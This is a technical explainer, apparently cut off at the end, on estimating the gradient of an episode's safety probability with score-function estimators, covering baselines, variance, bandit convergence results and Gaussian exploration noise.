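# Estimating the gradient of a safety probability from pass-or-fail episodes: why the estimates are noisy and what reduces the noise

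## The safety indicator and the gradient estimator

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to stay out of certain situations. The usual formulation assigns a penalty to each violation and caps the expected total. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a cap can allow a violation in every run as long as the total stays under the threshold, while in driving even one collision is too many. They instead constrain the probability that a whole run passes without any violation.

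The safety probability is easy to understand but awkward to train on, because each run yields only one bit, safe or unsafe. The algorithm has to work out from many runs which of perhaps thousands of parameters to change, and in which direction.

### Episodes, policies and the safe set

A robot must cross a room without touching anything. Twice a second it reads its position and picks a velocity. Each attempt, called an *episode*, ends after T = 20 decisions, whether or not the robot has crossed the room. The position at step t is the state sₜ, and the chosen velocity is the action aₜ. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The policy is random so that the robot tries different actions in the same state and can learn where they lead. The *safe set* contains every position in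 which the robot touches neither wall nor furniture.

The *safety indicator* G equals 1 if every state of the episode lies in the safe set, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write G as a product with one factor per state, equal to 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside, so a single unsafe state makes G equal 0. The *safety probability* p is the expected value of G under the current policy, and 1 − p is the failure probability. Chen et al. call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if p is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the robot may touch something in at most one crossing in twenty.

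Training moves θ along the gradient ∇p, the list of derivatives of p with respect to each parameter. In practice, the update also includes a gradient for the task itself, because the robot could otherwise be perfectly safe by never leaving its starting point.

### Why G has no useful derivative

Differentiating G with respect to θ within each episode cannot give an estimate of ∇p, because G is a step function of the robot's path. If the robot cleared the table by ten centimetres, moving its path by a millimetre leaves G at 1, and if it drove well into the table, the same change leaves G at 0. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the edge of the safe set, where it does not exist, so averaging it over episodes gives zero whatever the value of ∇p.

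Even with a smoothed step, calculating the effect of θ on the path would require derivatives of the environment's dynamics, including effects such as wheel slip, motor lag or a rug. These derivatives describe how a small change in each velocity command alters the next position, and then the one after that. The people training the robot usually do not have them.

The probability p varies smoothly with θ even though G jumps, because the parameters set how probable each path is and those probabilities change gradually. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways to estimate the gradient of an average with respect to the parameters of the underlying distribution, and describes three families of estimator. Pathwise estimators differentiate the function through the sample, which fails here because G jumps. Measure-valued estimators replace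 the derivative of the distribution with a difference between two other distributions, which generally requires extra runs for every parameter and therefore a lot of computation for a neural network. Score-function estimators differentiate the probability of the sample instead of the function.

### Deriving the estimator

Let τ stand for a complete path of states and actions, μ for the distribution of starting states and q for the unknown dynamics. The probability of the path is a product:

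P(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · q(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · q(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The safety probability is the sum of G(τ)·P(τ) over all paths. (For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.) Each path carries a fixed label, safe or unsafe, so θ enters only through P. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P,

∇p = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ G(τ) P(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[G · ∇log P(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log μ(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

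Here the dynamics drop out. Neither μ nor q contains θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the middle term survives. Its gradient is the *score*:

S = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), and therefore **∇p = E[G·S]**

The algorithm can compute S exactly because it has the policy's formula. The room affects the estimate only through the paths the robot actually drives. Averaging G·S over N episodes gives the *score-function estimator*, whose expected value is ∇p.

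*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity in this way and gives two conditions that are together sufficient for it. First, log π must be continuously differentiable in θ. Second, near any θ, the gradient of log π must stay below a common bound for all states and actions. A Gaussian policy violates the second condition because it can in principle pick an arbitrarily large velocity. Cutting off extreme actions and keeping the policy's variables within bounds makes that condition hold.

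A step along S makes the actions just taken more likely, so the estimator reinforces whatever the robot did in a safe crossing. After a collision, G = 0, so every unsafe episode contributes zero to the estimate. Chen and colleagues name this as a weakness of the method.

The idea is older than its use for safety. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method its other name, REINFORCE, and treated the case of one reward at the end of an episode, building on his own reports from 1986 onwards. People simulating queues and computer systems developed the method in parallel. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, derived the estimator for any cost that depends on the whole path of a Markov chain, and credited earlier variants from 1986 to Reiman and Weiss, to Rubinstein and to himself. Glynn (1990),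 in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, extended it to more general processes. Chen and colleagues presented their 2022 formula as, to their knowledge, the first explicit gradient for a probabilistic safety constraint. Mestres and colleagues derive it directly from Glynn's identity, which seems the right way to see it, because a safety indicator is a function of the path.

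### The score averages to zero

In any state, the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1 whatever θ is. The gradient of that sum is therefore zero:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Each decision's term in S therefore has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so E[S] = 0. An empty room with no walls gives the same result. There, G is always 1 and p cannot change, so the identity reduces to 0 = E[S].

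It follows that subtracting a constant b from G does no harm to the average:

E[(G − b)·S] = ∇p − b·E[S] = ∇p

The number b is a *baseline*. It can vary, as long as it does not depend on the action whose score it multiplies. Mestres and colleagues let it vary with the history up to that action, and Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that it may use the results of other, independently sampled episodes. Only safe episodes contribute to the estimate when b = 0, and only unsafe ones when b = 1, in which case they push the policy away from the actions it took. Both versions have the same mean, but their noise can differ enormously, and a badly chosen baseline can increase the noise.

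Setting b = p gives ∇p = E[(G − p)·S], which is the covariance of G and S. Williams already described his algorithms as measuring a correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in performance. Because G takes only two values, the covariance has a simple form:

∇p = p(1 − p) · (E[S | safe] − E[S | unsafe])

The gradient is the average score of safe episodes minus that of unsafe ones, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an episode is safe. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99 crossings out of 100. A batch of 1,000 episodes then contains about 990 safe ones, and with no baseline, each contributes its full score vector S. Because the mean score over all episodes is zero and nearly all episodes are safe, these vectors nearly cancel, and the gradient is the small remainder.

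### How many episodes an estimate takes

The *variance* of a one-episode estimate g = (G − b)·S is its expected squared distance from the true gradient, or equivalently the sum of the variances of its coordinates. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient gives the *noise-to-signal ratio*:

R = Var(g) / ‖∇p‖²

Averaging N independent episodes divides the variance by N. The typical error (root mean square), as a fraction of the gradient's length, is then √(R/N). To bring that fraction down to ε takes about

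N = R / ε²

episodes. If R is 100, an error of 10% takes 10,000 episodes and an error of 50% takes 400. Glynn notes that this square-root rate is typically the best one can expect of a Monte Carlo method, that is, one that averages random samples. Real savings therefore have to come from a smaller R.

Training does not strictly need an accurate gradient at every update. Chen and colleagues use one episode per update and take small steps, so the noise averages out over many updates. A larger R still increases the number of episodes needed, because smaller steps mean more updates.

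R depends partly on the length of the episode. Each decision adds a term to S, and because every term has mean zero given the past, the terms are uncorrelated and their mean squared lengths add. If the robot made 40 equally random decisions instead of 20, the mean squared length of S would double, while G would remain a single bit. In 1987, Glynn found the corresponding linear growth in the variance of estimates for long-running systems, and said that Reiman and Weiss had observed it before him.

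Estimating p itself is much easier, and none of this affects it. The estimate is the fraction of safe episodes, with variance p(1 − p)/N. At p = 0.95, about 1,900 crossings are enough to estimate p with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, however many decisions each crossing involves and however many parameters the policy has. The same crossings may provide very little information about which way to move θ.

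Mestres and colleagues give separate sufficient numbers of episodes for estimating the probability and its gradient. The number for the gradient has an extra factor of d, the number of policy parameters, and also includes a logarithm of d. Suppose d is 1,000, no single-episode value (of the constraint or of any coordinate of the gradient) exceeds 1 in size, the estimators are unbiased, and both errors must stay below 0.1 with 95% confidence. By their formula, about 880 episodes are then enough for the probability and about 2.3 million for the gradient. These numbers come from a worst-case bound on absolute error, which assumes every coordinate is as noisy as its range permits, so they overstate what a typical policy needs. R is a better guide to an actual case, but computing it requires knowing the gradient.

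### One verdict for every action

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a simple way to remove some of this noise. Suppose each step the robot takes adds to an electricity bill, and the aim is to lower the total. The plain estimator multiplies the whole bill by the whole score, which for 20 steps means 400 products of one step's cost with one action's score. The cost of step 3 is already fixed when the robot chooses its action at step 10. Given the past, that action's score has mean zero, so the product of the two also has mean zero and only adds noise. The algorithm can therefore drop all 190 products in which the cost comes before the action. Glynn used this simplification for costs that add up along the path, and Williams sketched the same idea for rewards that arrive throughout an episode.

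The safety indicator has no earlier rewards to drop. Its only reward arrives after all 20 actions, so crediting each action only with later rewards gives G·S again. Chen and colleagues note that the usual formula credits an action only with what follows it, while this one credits each action with the outcome of the whole episode. The algorithm also cannot drop the early factors of G as it drops early costs, because they multiply the later ones. Without them, a robot that hit the table at step 2 and then drove safely would get credit for the later driving.

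There is a partial exception when a bumper records the moment of contact. The robot's actions after first contact cannot change the verdict, so setting the baseline to zero from then on removes their scores from the estimate without adding bias. This removes some of the noise from unsafe episodes but none from safe ones, and it is not possible when the verdict comes only at the end of the episode.

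Language models graded on a finished answer are in that last position. Han and Hu treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and give every token a reward of zero except the one that ends the answer. The dynamics are known in this case, since the next state is the text so far plus the new token, but an answer of 1,000 tokens still has only one pass-or-fail result for 1,000 actions. Williams remarked in 1992 that the episodic form of his algorithm was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. Assigning credit more precisely requires information that the final result does not contain, such as a learned estimate, called a critic, of the probability that the rest of the episode will be safe.

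## A two-action policy worked by hand

With one parameter and two actions, every quantity in the estimator has a formula, so the effect of a baseline can be calculated exactly. Suppose that at each of its T decisions the robot either steers round the table, which is always safe, or squeezes past it, which always ends in a knock. It picks the safe action with probability q, wherever it is and whatever it did before. The parameter θ sets q through the sigmoid function, which turns any real number into a probability:

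q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely, and raising θ brings q closer to 1. A knock makes the episode unsafe but does not end it.

### Gradient, variance and ratio

The decisions are independent, so the safety probability is p = q^T. The derivative of q with respect to θ is q(1 − q), and the chain rule gives

∇p = T · q^(T−1) · q(1 − q) = pT(1 − q)

The score needs one more derivative. A safe action adds 1 − q to S and a risky action subtracts q. If K of the T actions are safe, then

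S = K(1 − q) − (T − K)q = K − Tq

which is the number of safe actions minus the number expected. In a safe episode K equals T, so S is T(1 − q). With no baseline, the one-episode estimate G·S therefore takes just two values: T(1 − q) after a safe episode and 0 after an unsafe one. Its mean is pT(1 − q), as it should be, and its variance is

Var(G·S) = p(1 − p) · T²(1 − q)²

Dividing by the squared gradient cancels the factor T²(1 − q)² and leaves

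R = (1 − p) / p

The gradient estimate has the same noise-to-signal ratio as an estimate of p from counting safe episodes. Every safe episode has the same score here, so the gradient estimate is the fraction of safe episodes times a known number. The algorithm does not have to identify which of many choices made an episode safe.

With T = 20 and q = 0.8, the robot looks fairly careful at any single decision, but p is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, or one safe crossing in 87. R is about 86, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 8,600 episodes. At q = 0.99, p is about 0.82, R is about 0.22, and 22 episodes are enough to reach the same error. An untrained robot with q = 0.5 crosses safely once in 1,048,576 attempts, so R is 1,048,575.

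Longer episodes raise R because they lower p. At q = 0.99, lengthening the episode from 20 to 1,000 decisions raises R from 0.22 to about 23,000. If q also rises enough to keep p fixed, R does not change.

### Why p(1 − p) is a poor guide

The variance of a single verdict, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, but R is only 1 there, so gradients are not hardest to estimate when half the episodes fail. Between q = 0.8 and q = 0.99, p(1 − p) grows 13-fold, from 0.011 to 0.149, while R shrinks by a factor of 385.

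The full variance of the gradient estimate is not a much better guide. For T = 20 it peaks at about 0.43, near q = 0.90 and p = 0.11, and falls towards zero on both sides. At q = 0.8 the variance is 0.18, less than half the peak, but R is 11 times higher than at the peak because the squared gradient has fallen faster than the variance. Both contain the factor T²(1 − q)², but when p is small the rest of the variance is roughly proportional to p, and the rest of the squared gradient is proportional to p².

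The gradient also goes to zero as q approaches 1, where almost no improvement is possible. Near that limit, the gradient is approximately 1 − p. In this example the noise shrinks even faster, so R goes to zero. This result depends on having no baseline and only one parameter.

### The best constant baseline

Every constant b gives the same expected gradient, so b can serve purely to reduce noise. For a policy with any number of parameters, the variance of the one-episode estimate is

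Var = E[(G − b)²‖S‖²] − ‖∇p‖²

The last term does not involve b. Since G² = G, the first term expands to

(1 − 2b) · E[G‖S‖²] + b² · E[‖S‖²]

This is a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

**b\* = E[G‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]**

So b\* is the average of G weighted by each episode's squared score. For a pass-or-fail verdict, it is the share of the total squared score that comes from safe episodes. Using any other constant b adds E[‖S‖²] · (b − b\*)² to the variance.

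Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit Dayan with finding, in 1990, the best baseline for a single decision between two actions. It weights each action's mean reward by the probability of the other action. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the baseline as a control variate, a standard Monte Carlo method that subtracts a quantity with a known average. They derived the best baseline for processes that run indefinitely, and the squared-distance formula for the extra variance from using a different one. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) gives a short derivation like the one above.

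For the robot, E[S²] is the variance of the number of safe actions, Tq(1 − q), and E[G·S²] is pT²(1 − q)². Hence

b\* = pT(1 − q) / q

This equals the probability that exactly one of the T actions is risky. When T = 1, it reduces to 1 − q, which agrees with Dayan's formula, and the noise disappears because the estimate is q(1 − q) whether the action is safe or risky.

With 20 decisions, the choice of baseline has these effects:

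| Baseline | Variance, q = 0.8 | R, q = 0.8 | Variance, q = 0.99 | R, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.182 | 86 | 0.0060 | 0.22 |
| b = p | 0.179 | 84 | 0.085 | 3.2 |
| b = ½ | 0.80 | 375 | 0.023 | 0.85 |
| b = 1 | 3.01 | 1,417 | 0.139 | 5.2 |
| b = b\* | 0.172 | 81 | 0.0006 | 0.021 |

At q = 0.99, subtracting the mean makes the variance 14 times larger, while b\* makes it 11 times smaller. The difference comes from how much each kind of episode contributes to the estimate. A safe crossing has a score of 0.2, and a crossing with one risky action has a score of −0.8. Without a baseline, they contribute 0.2 and 0. Subtracting p = 0.82 changes the contributions to 0.04 and 0.65, so the estimate varies widely with the number of failures in the batch. With b\* = 0.165, they are 0.167 and 0.132, so it hardly matters which of the two occurs. Crossings with two or more risky actions contribute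 more, but they make up only 1.7% of crossings.

At q = 0.8, even the best constant b removes only about 6% of the variance, lowering R by exactly T(1 − q)/q, which is 5. Almost all the noise comes from whether a safe crossing happens to occur. A batch of 100 episodes has a 31% chance of containing none. Such a batch gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero when b = 0, while a positive b makes it push the policy away from whatever the robot did in those 100 failures.

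### When subtracting the mean helps

The variance is a symmetric parabola in b with its minimum at b\*, so b = p gives lower variance than b = 0 whenever p is closer to b\* than zero is. In the example, this happens when T(1 − q)/q exceeds one half. With 20 decisions, subtracting the mean reduces the variance when p is below about 0.61 and increases it when p is above that. For long episodes the threshold approaches e^(−1/2), also about 0.61. The mean is exactly the best constant when T(1 − q) = q, which with 20 decisions happens when p is about 0.38.

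A robot that is already 95% safe is well inside the range where using the mean as a baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier. R is 0.053 without a baseline and 17.5 with b = p, so getting the error down to 10% takes about 5 episodes without the baseline and about 1,750 with it.

This result seems to conflict with the common advice to subtract the average reward. Sutton proposed that baseline in 1984 on intuitive grounds, and Dayan later found a better one in experiments with two actions. Weaver and Tao then proved that the average is the best constant baseline in a limiting case, for an agent that acts indefinitely and collects a reward at every step. A discount factor sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards. As that factor approaches 1 and the run grows longer, b\* approaches the long-run average reward. In their test on a three-state system, the best baseline rose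 from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to nearly the full average at 0.99.

The theorem holds because, in that limit, most of the rewards credited to an action arrive long after its effect on the system has faded, so they are almost unrelated to the size of the action's score. A short episode with a single pass-or-fail result at the end has no such later rewards.

Greensmith and colleagues state the condition more generally, saying that the mean is a good baseline if the squared score and the return are nearly independent. On the same kind of three-state problem, they found that the mean gave more accurate gradient estimates than no baseline, and that the best constant was better still. The condition fails badly for the robot at q = 0.99, where the average squared score is 0.91 for unsafe episodes and 0.04 for safe ones.

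### Reward coding as a baseline

Anyone who defines a reward for safety also chooses a baseline, often without noticing. A reward of 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one gives the estimator with b = 0. A reward of 0 for a safe episode and −1 for an unsafe one replaces G with G − 1, which is the same as setting b = 1. A reward of +1 for a safe episode and −1 for an unsafe one equals 2(G − ½), which sets b = ½ and doubles every gradient. The doubling leaves R unchanged and acts like a larger step size.

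At q = 0.8, penalising failure needs 16.5 times as many episodes as rewarding safety for the same relative error. About 99% of crossings fail at this q, and each failure contributes its whole score under the penalty. At q = 0.99, only a minority of crossings fail, but penalising failure still needs 23 times as many episodes. For this policy, penalising failure is at least as noisy as rewarding safety whenever an episode has two or more decisions, because the probability of exactly one risky action is then at most one half.

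A bonus for finishing the episode, safe or not, also shifts the baseline. Adding a bonus of 1 to the 0-or-1 reward is equivalent to setting b = −1. The bonus gives the robot no information, but it raises R at q = 0.99 from 0.22 to about 10.

### Adding a choice that does not affect safety

Real policies make many choices that don't affect whether an episode passes. Suppose the robot also switches a lamp on or off at each step, with probability ½ for each, and a second parameter controls the lamp through its own sigmoid. Each lamp decision adds +½ or −½ to that parameter's score, so over T = 20 steps the squared score averages T/4 = 5. The lamp cannot affect safety, so the true derivative with respect to this parameter is zero, and any nonzero estimate of it is noise.

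The lamp's score is independent of G, so the variance it contributes is

(T/4) · E[(G − b)²] = 5 · [p(1 − p) + (p − b)²]

This variance is smallest at b = p. At q = 0.99 it is about 4.1 with no baseline and 0.74 with the mean as the baseline. Both values are far larger than those in the steering coordinate, where subtracting the mean raised the variance from 0.006 to 0.085. For the two parameters together, subtracting the mean reduces the variance from 4.10 to 0.83 and R from 153 to 31.

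The best constant baseline for the combined policy is 0.793, close to the mean, p = 0.818. It is a weighted average of the best values for the two coordinates, 0.165 for steering and 0.818 for the lamp, with weights proportional to their average squared scores of 0.198 and 5. Using the mean instead raises the variance by only 0.4%. The mean would still be better than no baseline even if each crossing had one lamp decision instead of 20.

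This is why subtracting the mean usually reduces the total noise in large models. Most of their parameters control choices that barely affect a given verdict, such as the wording of a correct answer. When b = 0 and most episodes are safe, each safe episode reinforces all of those choices at full strength. Subtracting the mean removes most of that effect. It makes the few informative coordinates noisier, but they account for a small share of the total noise.

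Unequal scores can still matter in a large model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to weight pass-or-fail answers when training language models, calculates how much. Let ν be the average squared score of failures divided by that of successes. Then b = p is the best constant only if ν = 1, but the penalty for using it grows slowly as ν moves away from 1. At any p, using b = p keeps the mean squared length of the estimate within 10% of its minimum if ν is between 0.54 and 1.86. If failed answers were 1.4 times as long as successful ones and had 1.35 times the squared score per token, ν would be 1.89, just outside that range. For the robot at q = 0.99, ν is about 23 for steering alone and 1.17 with the lamp.

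The lamp also changes what happens as the robot becomes safer:

| Safety probability | R with b = 0 | R with b = p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 113 | 111 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 11 |
| 0.82 | 153 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 2,006 | 118 |
| 0.99 | about 50,000 | 598 |

R now rises towards both ends. Near p = 1 the squared gradient shrinks like (1 − p)², while the noise shrinks only like 1 − p with the mean subtracted as a baseline, and hardly at all without a baseline. So each tenfold reduction in the failure probability multiplies R by about 10 with the baseline and by about 100 without it. The steering-only example, in which a very safe policy was the easiest to improve, was the exception. Han and Yang (2026) used the same ratio in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* and found that it typically rises as controllers with random Gaussian actions approach their optimum.

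### Same variance, different outcome

The baseline can affect learning through more than the noise in a single estimate, which is all we have considered so far. When a policy collects its own data, each update changes which actions the agent will try next, and so which mistakes it can still correct. Standard guarantees for noisy gradient methods depend on the gradient, its variance and the curvature of the objective. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that these quantities are not enough to describe learning in this setting.

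Their test uses the symmetry of the parabola. The baselines b\* + ε and b\* − ε produce exactly the same variance, so any difference in learning must come from something else. They tried such pairs on bandits, which are problems with a single decision and an immediate reward, where each action is called an arm. Most of their results concern the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient so that a step is measured by how much it changes the action probabilities. In a bandit with one parameter per arm, sampling arm a changes its parameter by

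α(r − b) / π(a)

where α is the step size and r the reward. Because of the division by π(a), a rarely chosen arm receives a very large step when it does come up.

The simplest of these bandits is the robot with T = 1, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. For any fixed b between 0 and 1, either sample moves the policy towards the better arm, because the good arm's reward is above the baseline and the bad arm's is below it. If b is negative, even the bad arm's reward is above the baseline, so choosing that arm makes it more likely next time. Chung and colleagues proved that the agent can then pick the bad arm forever with positive probability. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps with b = −1, which is equivalent to the finishing bonus described above. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the wrong arm.

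Adding a third arm shows that noise alone does not explain the failures, because even the minimum-variance baseline b\*, which works perfectly in the two-armed bandit, can then fail. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. During training, b\* can fall below 0.7. Each pull of the middle arm then reinforces it, and the policy may settle there before it has tried the best arm often enough, as happened in some of the 15 plotted runs. With b\* − ½, runs also ended on the middle arm, and they committed quickly. With b\* + ½, every run reached the best arm, although the variance is the same as with b\* − ½.

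Chung and colleagues proved that in a three-arm bandit of this kind, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can fail to converge to the best arm. A baseline between the two highest rewards gives gradient estimates with more variance, but the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 because a sample from any arm raises the best arm's probability.

The same arithmetic applies to safety training. If an action keeps the episode safe 70% of the time, its average value of G − b is 0.7 − b. Any baseline below 0.7 therefore reinforces that action on average when the agent samples it, even if a perfectly safe alternative exists. With b = 0, every action that is ever safe is reinforced. The bandit proofs assume fixed rewards, so they do not give the probability of getting stuck when the pass-or-fail result is random.

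Chung and colleagues call an agent's behaviour *committal* when a low baseline makes it repeat what it has just done. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat its recent actions, which slows learning but keeps it trying alternatives. They also tested a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the room furthest from the start. To isolate the baseline's effect, they calculated the value of each action exactly. With the baseline 1 below its minimum-variance level, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines tended to earn more, although their policies stayed too random to reach the optimum fully.

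This gives a reason to use the mean even where it adds noise. The difference between the two baselines is

p − b\* = −Cov(G, ‖S‖²) / E[‖S‖²]

As a policy improves, its successful actions become likely and their scores small, so the covariance tends to turn negative and p rises above b\*. In the steering example, this gap made the gradient estimate with the mean baseline so noisy at q = 0.99. In the three-arm bandit, a similar gap kept the agent from settling on an arm too early. Every run with the mean reward as its baseline moved toward the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

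### How fast a policy may commit

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a convergence theorem for the natural policy gradient on a bandit with any number of arms. Without a baseline, the method has a positive probability of converging to an inferior arm, even if rewards are positive and free of noise. With the current expected reward as the baseline, it converges to the best arm with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

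The difference arises when the agent, by chance, repeatedly draws the same inferior arm. Lower variance cannot explain it, because the variance is unbounded in both cases. As the policy settles on one arm, another arm's probability approaches zero, and dividing by that probability makes the rare updates from that arm very large.

Without a baseline, each draw of an arm adds roughly the same amount to that arm's parameter, and the chance of trying another arm falls exponentially. If that chance is 1/2 at the first update, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the agent has a probability of ½ · ¾ · ⅞ · …, or about 0.29, of staying on the same arm forever, and that arm may be the wrong one.

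With the expected reward as the baseline, the reinforcement of the inferior arm weakens as the policy picks it more often, because the expected reward approaches that arm's own reward and r − b approaches zero. The probability of trying another arm then falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. If that probability is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on over successive updates, the probability of having tried only the inferior arm after n updates is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. Eventually the agent samples a better arm, the expected reward rises above the inferior arm's reward, and the inferior arm starts to lose probability.

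The policy can take a long time to reach the best arm. In a simulation with 20 arms, Mei and colleagues started the policy with a probability of 0.88 on an arm with an expected reward of 0.95, when the best arm's was 0.97. Rewards were very noisy, with the best arm paying either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy's expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before the policy moved to the best arm. The theorem for noisy rewards also uses the true expected rewards to set both the baseline and the step size, and a robot learning from crashes does not know them.

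Later results suggest that the danger comes largely from the natural gradient's division by the action probability. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the ordinary gradient bandit algorithm, the one-decision case of the score-function method, converges to the best policy with constant step sizes. The noise in its updates vanishes as the policy settles, so the proof needs no separate technique to control it. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee to every constant step size.

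These theorems narrow the earlier warning, but it still applies. They establish where the ordinary gradient eventually converges, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* leaves the best possible finite-time rates to future work. Chung and colleagues had already proved eventual convergence for the ordinary gradient in their two-arm problem, but they still saw runs linger near the wrong arm when the baseline was negative. Within any realistic training budget, we cannot distinguish a run that would recover after millions of updates from one that would never recover.

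The optimiser can add a further effect. Decugis and colleagues studied Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Most of a language model's possible tokens do not appear in a given batch, but each sampled answer still changes their probabilities slightly, lowering them when G − b is positive and raising them when it is negative. These changes cancel on average when b = p. With another baseline, they leave a small net change in one direction, which Adam can enlarge to a full-sized step for every one of those tokens. Decugis and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient, and their simulations showed the same effect at ordinary settings for tokens that are sampled rarely enough.

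The choice of reward values affects the direction of training as well as its noise. Rewards of 1 and 0 always push the unsampled tokens down, which narrows the range of answers. Rewards of +1 and −1 push them up while fewer than half the answers succeed. A model with 7 billion parameters had an average success rate of 0.3 during training, so the +1 and −1 rewards spread probability onto tokens it had never tried.

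## A controller with Gaussian exploration noise

In the steering example, the robot chose between two actions. Most robot controllers instead set a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a motor torque, and explore by adding Gaussian noise to it. The gradient estimate then depends directly on σ, the standard deviation of that noise.

### The score of a Gaussian action

Let the policy compute a mean action μ from the state and add noise, so that a = μ + σε, where ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The logarithm of the action's probability density is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus terms without μ. Its derivative with respect to μ is

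(a − μ)/σ² = ε/σ

The score is therefore the action's random deviation divided by σ². The deviation is typically about σ, so the score is about 1/σ. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 metres per second makes a typical score ten times larger, because a small shift of a narrow bell curve changes the density at a given point by a much larger factor than the same shift of a wide one.

Many controllers also train σ, usually through its logarithm. The score for log σ is ε² − 1, which does not grow as σ shrinks, so the 1/σ effect applies only to the parameters that set the mean.

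Each decision adds a term ε/σ to the score S. These terms are uncorrelated, so when T decisions share one mean parameter, the variance of S is T/σ². Because G never exceeds 1, the variance of G·S is at most T/σ². For 20 decisions, this bound is 2,000 at σ = 0.1 and 200,000 at σ = 0.01.

*Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation* (Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues, 2011) proved upper bounds of this form for any bounded reward. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) extended them to a wider class of policies. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gave a version with T multiplied by the number of action dimensions.

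Zhao and colleagues also measured this growth on a one-dimensional system with σ = 1, using 100 episodes per gradient estimate. Lengthening the episodes from 10 to 50 steps raised the variance for the mean's parameter from 13 to 188 without a baseline, and from 0.09 to 0.55 with the best constant baseline. Part of the increase came from the reward, which was between 1 and 2 at every step and so added up to more in longer episodes. A safety indicator doesn't grow with episode length, so only the score's contribution would remain.

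Updating the controller more often increases the number of decisions even if the task takes no longer. In a ten-second crossing, a robot makes 20 decisions if it updates its velocity twice a second and 200 if it updates it 20 times a second. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) shows that in stochastic environments the variance of the policy gradient estimate grows without limit as the time step shrinks towards zero.

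One remedy is to draw the noise once per episode and add it to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. The score then has a single term, regardless of episode length. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this for long episodes in which actions have lasting effects and no good estimate of future reward is available. Episodes that end in a pass-or-fail result often fit that description. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the variance with parameter noise rose only from 0.97 to 1.66 without a baseline. The drawback is that each episode tests one random direction in parameter space, so the method can be slow when many parameters matter.

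### One decision and a limit

The smallest safety problem with Gaussian noise has one decision. Suppose the robot passes a table and stays clear of it if its sideways velocity a is below a limit c. The policy picks a = θ + σε, where θ is the only trainable parameter. The distance from the mean to the limit, measured in units of the noise, is

z = (c − θ)/σ

The safety probability is p = Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The gradient is −φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. It is negative because a higher mean velocity brings the robot closer to the table.

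With no baseline, the one-episode estimate is ε/σ if the robot stays clear and 0 if it does not. Its mean square is (Φ(z) − zφ(z))/σ². Dividing by the squared gradient and subtracting 1 gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

**R = (Φ(z) − zφ(z)) / φ(z)² − 1**

If a failure scores −1 and a safe pass scores 0, the numerator becomes 1 − Φ(z) + zφ(z). In the table, the margin c − θ stays at 0.2 metres per second while the noise decreases.

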